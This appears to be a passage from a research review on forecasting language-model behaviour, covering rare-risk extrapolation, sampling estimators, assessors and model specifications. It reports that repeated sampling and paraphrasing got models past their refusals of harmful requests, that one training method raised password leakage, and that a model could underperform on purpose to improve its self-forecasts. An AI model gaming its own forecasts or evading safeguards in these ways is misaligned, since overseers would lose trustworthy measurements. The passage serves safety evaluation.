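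Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is also 0.01%, and no query comes near the 50% threshold. But the aggregate risk, which is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once after trying all 10,000, is 63%.

### Extending the tail

The forecast starts by converting each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. Higher probabilities give higher scores. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

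$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to rarer queries. If the line still fits there, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by a constant amount, or equivalently shrinks $-\log p$ by a constant factor.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. Between these two points, $-\log p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The forecast reduces it by a quarter again each time the queries become ten times rarer.

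| One query in | $-\log p$ | Score $\psi$ | Elicitation probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.02 |

An evaluator who saw no query with a probability much above 0.001 would therefore expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that produces the behaviour in about 1 of every 50 attempts. The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 1. A straight line in $\log p$ itself would forecast a probability of 0.1 for the one-in-100,000 query, 1 for the one-in-a-million query, and impossible values above 1 for rarer queries.

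Small differences in the measured scores have large effects on the forecast. If the second measurement had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would have been 0.059, almost three times as high.

The main reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions, and one of them, the Gumbel family, has a tail of this shape. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family, by analogy with the smooth fall in a model's errors during training. The theory does not establish this, so the main support for the method is how well it forecasts.

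### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous substances. The researchers calculated how likely four Claude models were to give one particular answer to each query. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal model, which assumes that the scores of all queries, including extreme ones, follow a single bell curve.

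| | Straight-line tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log error is measured in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast was about 50 times too high or too low. Yet 72% of the straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

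The behaviour-frequency results give the clearest reason to model the tail separately. A bell curve fitted to typical queries was off by a factor of several thousand in estimating how many queries would cross a threshold that no test query had crossed.

Other experiments used behaviours closer to what a company would want to forecast. In one, the researchers estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%. In another, they gave a model 100,000 different system prompts and asked multiple-choice questions, including whether it would accept a temporary shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05 for the straight-line forecast and 0.12 for the log-normal model. When no system prompt in the test set had exceeded 50%, which is when a forecast is most useful, the errors were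 0.14 and 0.18.

None of these tests involved deployments of millions or billions of queries, because nobody could have calculated the true answer at that scale. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but they cannot confirm this from their data.

### When the test set misses a kind of input

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that even when this assumption holds, the forecast can fail in three ways.

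Some of the forecast error is noise from having only a few high scores. This noise usually makes the forecast too high, which may help explain why only 34% of the worst-query forecasts in the main experiment were too low. The tail can also bend away from the line in either direction. The forecast can also be too low because the later queries include a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

The third and most serious problem is that the test set may contain none of the queries that produce the behaviour. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that produces it half the time. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a million uses will include about 100. In that case, measuring the 1,000 elicitation probabilities more precisely would not help, because a model with this weakness would have exactly the same scores on the test queries as one without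 it.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user messages labelled toxic in the WildChat collection. The behaviour was a reply that begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest elicitation probability for all eleven open models they tried, which had 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, chosen for its large error, extrapolating from 250 messages to 2,050 gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 60. These messages came from one dataset, but the result is a reason not to rely on the forecast's better record with generated queries. Those queries came from a single set of instructions for each question and may have been more alike than real messages.

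One proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. The method repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, then adjusts the weights to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where users try to make a small model reveal a password, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60.

Training a model only for forecast accuracy is dangerous. A version of the method without safeguards cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but partly by making the model behave worse: the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks the part of each adjustment that would raise an input's risk score. Training on a score can also teach a model to misbehave in ways that the score doesn't measure, so Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking the trained model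 with other measurements. When they checked longer replies from larger models, they found no leaks after training.

### Sampling from a modified model

Forecasting from elicitation probabilities requires measuring them, which takes a lot of computation when the behaviour can take many forms and occurs once in 10,000 replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation with importance sampling. They sample from a modified model that shows the behaviour more often, then correct for the modification.

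If $p(y)$ is the original model's probability of reply $y$, and $q(y)$ is the modified model's, the estimate from $N$ replies of the modified model is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i)$$

where $\Phi(y)$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model answers a certain question in verse once in 10,000 replies, and the modification makes every such reply 2,000 times as likely. Of 500 replies from the modified model, about 100 will be in verse. Each counts as 1/2,000, so the estimate is 100/2,000/500, or 0.0001. In 500 replies from the original model, the evaluator would have had a 95% chance of seeing no verse at all.

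The input stays fixed, so the method measures only the randomness of sampling. It estimates the probability that someone who knows the exact input but not the random seed should assign to the behaviour.

Angell and colleagues modify the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity as it writes. They find these numbers by comparing the model's average activity on examples with and without the behaviour. They can keep the modified model close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. On tests that included flattery and invented facts, the method matched estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

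Testing only one reply per request can miss harmful behaviour that appears when a model is sampled many times. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always took the most probable token. When researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

Rewording a request also changed the estimated probability, often by several orders of magnitude. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. In one case, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the most effective paraphrase. Directly sampling 10,000 replies could not have confirmed the lower figure, but it did confirm that the riskiest paraphrases produced the behaviour more often. The probability therefore depends on the exact wording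 of a request, and it is almost impossible to estimate from what the user asks for alone.

Such estimates can still be useful in a forecast. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats direct estimation and forecasting as complementary, because more accurate elicitation probabilities should improve the forecast.

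The method needs access to the weights and a judge that can recognise the behaviour. The judge's false positives limit how rare a behaviour the method can measure. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 replies that don't show the behaviour, the estimated rate will average at least about 0.1%, however rare the behaviour is.

### Routes that the modified model misses

Importance sampling is correct on average as long as the modified model can produce every relevant reply, but it can still be badly wrong in a typical test. Suppose the original model also answers in French verse three times in 10,000 replies, which raises the true rate of verse from 0.0001 to 0.0004, but the modification reduces French verse to once in 100,000. Most samples of 500 replies from the modified model will contain no French verse and will give an estimate of about 0.0001, a quarter of the true rate. About one sample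 in 200 will contain a French poem, which counts as 30 replies because the modified model makes it 30 times less likely. That pushes the estimate above 0.06, about 150 times too high.

If the modified model misses some ways of producing the behaviour, the evaluator cannot see this in the usual sample, because the replies that do appear all have similar weights. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such gaps by training the modified model to produce the behaviour more often, with a penalty for concentrating on a few ways of producing it. The strength of the penalty changes during training according to how uneven the weights of the sampled replies are. The researchers acknowledge that no finite sample can prove that the modified model covers every way of producing the behaviour.

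To check their estimates, they needed rare behaviours whose true probabilities they could find independently. They chose neutral ones, mainly whether a given token appears anywhere in a short text. For these there is a shortcut. While the model writes an ordinary text, the evaluator adds up the probability of the target token at each step until the token appears:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbb{I}\{v \notin y_{<\ell}\}$$

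Here $v$ is the token, $L$ is the length of the text, and $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before step $\ell$. The average of this sum over many texts is exactly the probability that the token appears. Every text contributes to the estimate, even if none of them contains the token. Counting appearances alone would take about 100 billion texts to measure a probability of one in a billion to within 10%.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. For single tokens with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even including the training of the modified model. On the smaller model, 128 samples gave estimates usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is impressive for such rare events, but the search was easy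 to direct, because raising a token's probability is an obvious way to make it appear. A company worried that an agent might delete important files would need a similarly good way to direct the search towards a much more complicated event.

Other methods avoid building a modified model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explores unusual outputs by making successive changes to a text. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, that approach found no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but regularly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the behaviour. The model's internal activity guides the choice. Such a method keeps the estimate correct by giving copies less weight, so that if it continues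 one unfinished reply in ten ways, each counts for a tenth. (A later section covers methods that calculate rare outputs from the weights.)

### Sampling over inputs with RareTrap

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to vary the random draw that produces a reply while keeping the prompt fixed. For most of the models tested, RareTrap instead varies the prompt and keeps the draw fixed. The method comes from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which defines a probability distribution over prompts and estimates how much of it leads to a behaviour. The paper studies two harmless but costly behaviours: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly.

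Each prompt starts as 200 random numbers. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the space where a small language model, the surrogate, represents its tokens. The nearest token to each point goes into the prompt. The 40 tokens need not form a sentence, but the procedure has the advantage that every prompt has a well-defined probability.

RareTrap then approaches the rare behaviour in stages. In one test of OLMo 3 7B, it began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 479 tokens. RareTrap made small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts and accepted only changes that kept the reply above 479 tokens, until it had 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth now reached 992 tokens. After another round, 38.5% of the replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore

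$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.385 = 0.00385$$

This took 2,800 runs of the model. Random prompts would have produced about 11 such replies in the same number of runs, so the method was only modestly more efficient here. Its advantage grows for rarer behaviours, because each tenfold drop in probability adds only 900 runs. Eshra and colleagues compared four estimates with direct sampling, and the averages over repeated runs agreed. They make no claim about accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

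The open models always chose the most probable token, so, apart from rounding differences, a given prompt either always led to the behaviour or never did. The estimated probability therefore comes entirely from the choice of prompt, and it can change greatly with the surrogate. The table shows the estimated probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens when the surrogate is the tested model itself and when it is the small model Qwen3-0.6B.

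| Model | Surrogate: the model itself | Surrogate: Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron Nano has the highest rate of the five models in the first column and the second lowest in the other. The second column compares the models more fairly because all five received prompts from the same distribution. Neither column estimates how often users would see the behaviour, and Eshra and colleagues reject that reading. Their prompts seem to be far from ordinary use, because in 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts produced behaviour that the paper describes as rare under ordinary prompts.

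RareTrap needs only prompts and replies, so it also works on commercial models. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models ran with their providers' default random sampling, so these figures reflect randomness in the sampling as well as in the input. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude. The 39-fold gap is therefore a difference between two services on one artificial set of prompts, and much of it may not be due to the models' weights.

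## Predicting benchmark scores and single successes

It is usually much easier to predict how many problems out of a thousand a model will solve than whether it will solve a particular one, because chance successes and failures largely cancel out over many problems. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, and the results are independent, it will solve between about 670 and 730 of them 95% of the time. On a single problem, a forecaster who knows only the 70% figure can do no better than predict success, and will be wrong 30% of the time.

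This helps only a forecaster who knows the 70% figure. The forecaster can get it by testing an existing model, but has to extrapolate it from a trend if the model hasn't been trained yet.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns during training to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, and is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss falls in a regular way as developers increase the computing power, the amount of training data or the number of weights. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. For computing power $C$, a simple version is

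$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by 11%, and a further tenfold increase lowers it by another 11%. On a graph with logarithmic axes the points form a straight line. Developers can fit the line to small, cheap models and extend it to a large one before they pay for the training.

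*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats scaling laws as forecasts about hypothetical systems at a coarse level. Such a forecast is based on a few numbers about the training. Those numbers nearly determine the average loss on a large body of text, but they are almost no help in predicting the answer to any particular question. They don't directly give a benchmark score either, and researchers disagree about how well the loss predicts the score.

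### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models scored close to chance and larger ones scored far above it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If many abilities are emergent, a company cannot know what its next model can do before training it.

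Schaeffer and co-authors replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a correct answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability $a$, its success rate under this scoring is $a^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Perfect ten-token answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, and a tester might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether. The tester can see the steady improvement by scoring each token separately. A developer who had measured per-token accuracy in small models could have extended that trend and calculated the success rate from it.

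The calculation also magnifies errors in the per-token forecast. If the developer forecasts a per-token accuracy of 0.93 and the true figure is 0.95, the forecast for perfect answers will be 48% instead of 60%.

### What the scoring explanation leaves open

The table depends on the assumption that errors are independent. At a per-token accuracy of 0.95, a ten-token answer contains half an error on average. If no answer contains more than one error, half of the answers contain one and the success rate is 50%. If errors always come ten at a time, only 5% of the answers contain any and the success rate is 95%. To predict the success rate, a forecaster therefore needs to know how errors cluster as well as the per-token accuracy. Errors probably do cluster in arithmetic, because one wrong digit can make the next one wrong.

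To forecast a multiple-choice score, a developer has to predict the probabilities a model will give the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 30% and no wrong option more than 25%, so its top choice is correct. A larger model gives the right option 40% but one of the wrong options 45%. Its top choice is wrong, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the small model did.

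The reply also assumes that per-token accuracy rises smoothly. It explains why a smooth trend can look like a jump, but not why accuracy on a particular task starts to rise at one model size rather than another. The jump in perfect answers still matters in practice, because a user who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from nine correct digits out of ten. As per-digit accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the number of usable ten-digit answers grows more than fivefold.

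Other researchers have looked for a threshold in training loss below which an ability appears, or have explained many of the abilities as in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its prompt. A reliable loss threshold would make even a real jump predictable, because developers could use a scaling law to estimate how much computing power they need to reach the threshold.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that all these debates miss the point and that emergence is a real property of the network. He reasons that each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but an ability such as recognising cats is spread across the weights and belongs to the network as a whole. He adds that networks are nonlinear and extremely sensitive to small changes. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion affected training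 as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones.

He may well be right that such abilities belong to the whole network, but when they appear could still be predictable. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict, even though it belongs to no single molecule. The sensitivity can make a trained network's answers to particular questions almost impossible to foresee from its training plan, but scaling laws would not hold if it disturbed the average loss to the same degree. Similarly, the positions of the planets become unpredictable even though their orbits keep their shape.

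Havlík accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, but says nobody can establish in advance whether it will recognise the next picture of a cat, because there are no rules to check, only a percentage of past successes. Running the network on the picture would settle the question. It is difficult to find a method that needs less computation than running the network and is more informative than the percentage.

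### Assessors

An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates, before a model runs, whether it will succeed on a given task. To build one, researchers run the model on many tasks, record which it gets right, and train a second program to predict these results from features of the tasks. If $x_i$ stands for the features of task $i$, $v_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $a(x_i)$ is the assessor's forecast, they look for the assessor that achieves

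$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a(x_i) - v_i\right)^2$$

This is the first section's definition of unpredictability (the lowest expected loss that a predictor with limited resources can reach), applied to a sample of $n$ tasks with the Brier score as the loss. An assessor's expected loss on new tasks gives only an upper bound on a model's unpredictability. A high loss may mean that the model's successes follow no simple pattern, or that the researchers chose the wrong features or the wrong type of assessor.

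*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which Burnell and colleagues predicted whether AI agents would succeed at navigation tasks in a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics. The loss fell as the description improved.

| What the forecast uses | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The more common outcome, forecast with certainty | 0.453 |
| The success rate of all agents together | 0.248 |
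| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 |
| The agent and three features of the task | 0.154 |
| The agent and all recorded features of the task | 0.148 |

The first two forecasters have almost the same information. The second does much better only because it states a probability instead of a certainty. The three features in the fourth row were the size of the reward, its distance and its position along one axis. The remaining features improved the forecast very little.

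Assessors can also save money. In a 2022 study of GPT-3 models reformatting data, researchers trained a small assessor and rejected every task it gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures but also lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55.2% on all tasks to 69.2% on those that remained.

An ordinary assessor needs thousands of results from the model it is meant to predict. In *100 instances is all you need* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo tried to avoid this by training a single assessor on the results of many earlier models. To forecast a new model's result on a task, the assessor uses the task's features and the model's results on a small set of reference tasks. This worked about as well as an assessor trained on the new model's full results when the type of task was familiar, but the forecasts were worse on unfamiliar types.

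### Scoring a model and an assessor together

Predictability alone does not make a model useful, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a benchmark that ranks pairs of a model and an assessor, which predicts whether the model will answer each question correctly. The assessor may use the model's internal activity from processing the question, but not the model's answer.

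They use several measures, because each one misses something:

- The Brier score depends on how often the model succeeds. An assessor that always forecasts the model's average gets 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time, though it separates successes from failures in neither case.
- Winkler's score corrects for this. An assessor that always forecasts the average gets 0 whatever the model, and a perfect one gets 1.
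- The AUROC is the chance that the assessor gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. It ignores whether the stated probabilities are accurate.
- The predictably valid region is the share of tasks that a user can accept, starting with those the assessor rates safest, while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit.

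Suppose a model solves 75 of 100 tasks. Of the 40 tasks its assessor rates safest, it solves 38, and of the next 40 it solves 28. A user who tolerates 5% errors can accept the first 40 tasks. A user who tolerates 20% can accept at least the first 80, of which the model solves 66, or 82.5%. A user who tolerates 25% can accept all 100, so they don't need the assessor.

The researchers tested 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test with more than 11,000 questions. To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, they built assessors by combining four ways of turning the question text into numbers with three types of classifier, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. Most assessors performed close to chance. The best had an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler's score near 0.15. When up to 20% of accepted questions could be answered wrongly, the best pairs could accept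 a fair share of the questions, largely because the best model was already right on 75% of them. The share fell sharply at a 10% limit and was close to zero for every pair at limits below 5%. The same assessors did worse still on a different benchmark.

No assessor beat a constant forecast for the weakest models. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that such models are intrinsically hard to predict. Another likely reason is that many MMLU-Pro questions are multiple choice with ten options, so many of a weak model's correct answers are lucky guesses, which the question text doesn't help predict.

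They also looked at the largest errors of one good assessor for GPT-4o. Its most confident wrong predictions of success were on short questions that seemed straightforward, and its most confident wrong predictions of failure were on very long ones, many of them about law or engineering. They attributed these errors to GPT-4o, since the assessor's estimates were reasonable. But the assessor saw only the question's text, so reasonable estimates don't show that the model behaved erratically. Finding out whether it did would require repeated runs of the same questions, or an assessor with a better description of them.

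### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues built such a description by writing rules for rating any question on 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five areas of knowledge, and two other sources of difficulty, the task's length and how unusual it is. Ratings run from 0 to 5 or above and are roughly logarithmic. For a level-4 question, it would take about 10,000 people to have a 95% chance that at least one of them could answer. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

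GPT-4o applied the rules to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings they agreed on.

Researchers can use the ratings to describe a model by its abilities instead of its average score. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, when no other demand of the question is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, and it correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. If the hardest questions were repeated many times, its average would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change. Average scores depend on the mix of questions, which is one reason a model's average on one benchmark poorly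 predicts its average on another.

To make forecasts, the researchers gave the 19 numbers to a random forest, an assessor that averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. They compared it with a second random forest that used a standard numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model of 8 billion weights that they trained to predict the result from the question. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 15 models, with the more accurate models counting for more.

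| Questions to predict | 19 ratings | Summary of the words | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the trained Llama model, but once GPT-4o had produced them, the assessor took four seconds to train, compared with 300 hours for the Llama model. The ratings had an advantage on unfamiliar material, where the summary of the words did slightly worse than guessing, presumably because the assessor had learned which words went with easy questions in its own training set. The forecasts from ratings were also well calibrated, with stated probabilities differing from actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new benchmarks.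 Averaging such forecasts over a whole benchmark should predict the score quite well, even when many of the single forecasts are wrong.

An AUROC of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks because the questions come from benchmarks of very different difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90% right on one benchmark and 30% on another of the same size. A forecaster who knows only which benchmark each question comes from would reach an AUROC of 0.81. This may partly explain why Pacchiardi and colleagues found no AUROC much above 0.7 within a single benchmark. Some of the predictive power also comes from the form of the questions. An assessor that used only length, unusualness and unguessability reached 0.74 on familiar tasks.

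Predictions for reasoning models lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, because an assessor can't learn where a model fails if the model rarely fails. The shortage would be worse for today's much stronger models, so the method needs harder questions to keep working.

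### Which errors could no assessor avoid?

Zhou and colleagues name several sources of uncertainty that they regard as irreducible, including lucky guesses, memorised test questions and the randomness of sampling.

Lucky guesses can limit how well an assessor predicts a model's success. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and picks at random among four options on the other half. Even an assessor that perfectly distinguished the two halves would have a Brier score of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.9. But if a language model with no good basis for an answer always takes the most probable token, its weights and the exact prompt determine its choice, apart from rounding. Someone who knew that the model tends to choose the first option when the probabilities are close could predict its success on these questions better than by giving each a 25% chance. The assessor's limit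 comes from the ratings, which don't include such details.

Memorisation is more clearly an omission. A developer with access to the training data can check whether it contains a question. Once a predictor has that information, memorised questions should be among the easiest to forecast. The researchers' rating of how unusual a question is already provides some of this information.

Sampling is the strongest candidate for irreducible randomness. The seed and the rest of the complete case determine each draw, so the outcome isn't strictly open. However, an assessor that doesn't run the model can't use the seed, because working out its effect would mean repeating the model's whole calculation. For such an assessor, the randomness in a single run is irreducible, but it hardly affects a forecast of how often the model would succeed in 1,000 attempts at the same question.

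The researchers also count errors by the automatic graders and by GPT-4o as a rater as irreducible, which is hard to reconcile with their expectation that these errors will shrink as language models improve. As with prompt wording in the first section, their list is best read as the uncertainty that remains for a predictor who has only the 19 ratings.

### How well people predict success

People are often poor at predicting how well a model will perform. Participants in Nicholas Carlini's online challenge forecast whether GPT-4 would answer various questions correctly, and did only slightly better than chance. Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that people who have seen some of a model's answers tend to overestimate how it will do on other questions, particularly with larger models and when the stakes are high.

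People sometimes misjudge a model's answers even when they have useful information. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), which shares some authors with the work on demand scales, found that people's ratings of a question's difficulty predicted the models' success well, but that people made little use of difficulty when deciding which answers to reject. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers, whether or not the answers were right.

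People can also misjudge how well they can predict a system. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." They then asked 200 people to predict the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts, and varied its randomness and whether it explained its decisions. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how often people predicted its output correctly. More randomness made their predictions worse without making the program feel less predictable.

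People who scored higher on the questionnaire still tended to predict the program better, but those who trusted it more predicted it less well. The program was much simpler than a chatbot, so these results are only suggestive for frontier models, but they are a reason to check users' predictions directly instead of asking users how confident they are.

### Do models predict themselves better than outsiders do?

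A language model can act as its own assessor if researchers read its confidence from the probabilities of its answer tokens or ask it how likely it is to succeed. In the GPT-3 study of data formatting, the largest model's own confidence predicted its success better than the outside assessor did, with a Brier score of 0.096 compared with 0.125. But the comparison was uneven, because the confidence was available only after the model had run, whereas the assessor used only the task. In 2024, Schellaert and colleagues found instead that assessors outperformed the models' own confidence across more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests.

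Later training can also make this confidence less reliable. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities were less well calibrated after training on human preferences. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns that training a model to forecast its own success can conflict with training it to succeed. The model could improve its forecasts by doing worse at the task.

To find out whether a model has special access to its own behaviour, researchers have to compare it with another predictor that has the same evidence. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on the same record of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, though only on fairly simple tasks. Song, Hu and Mahowald's *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their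 Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no such advantage. They asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, and compared the replies with the probabilities that the models assigned to actual text. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a closely similar model. The two findings are compatible because only Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves.

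## What a description of a model's character settles

People often describe a model as honest, cautious or eager to please, and some companies publish long documents on how their models should behave. These descriptions apply to every conversation, including kinds that nobody has tested, but they rarely determine a particular reply.

Suppose two models each decline 30 of 100 borderline medical questions. The word "cautious" describes both equally well, but if they have no declined questions in common, they behave differently on 60 of the 100. Someone who knows how cautious a model is can forecast how many questions it will decline without knowing which ones.

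A trait word such as "honest" can also be too vague to settle whether it applies to a reply, even if every word of the reply was predicted. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a parent's request for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The reply listed many scientific topics and left out those two. Two other language models checked it against OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's o3 found no falsehood in it, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that deliberately omitting established theories sacrificed factual accuracy.

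### Specifications as predictions

The most detailed descriptions of character come from developers. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says the document defines how the company wants its models to behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models is a constitution.

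A specification states what a developer wants, so it predicts a model's reply only if the text favours one kind of reply over the others and training has made the model reply that way.

Stated principles can favour different replies to the same request. Suppose a user asks which faults most often let people open hospital drug cabinets without a key, and says the question is for a security study. The April 2025 version of the Model Spec includes the principle "assume best intentions", which favours answering. It also restricts help that could cause harm, which favours refusing because a thief could use the answer. If the list of restricted content doesn't mention the subject, someone who has only the text could defend predicting either reply. Zhang and colleagues report that these two principles often conflict. Anthropic's constitution also sets both helpfulness and the avoidance of harm as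 aims, so predicting Claude's reply to such a request raises the same difficulty.

Developers can reduce such conflicts by ranking their rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the February 2025 version of the Model Spec as a five-level chain of command with specific rules for safety and performance. A chain of command settles conflicts between a user's wish and a company rule, but not between two company principles on the same level.

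### A stress test of the Model Spec

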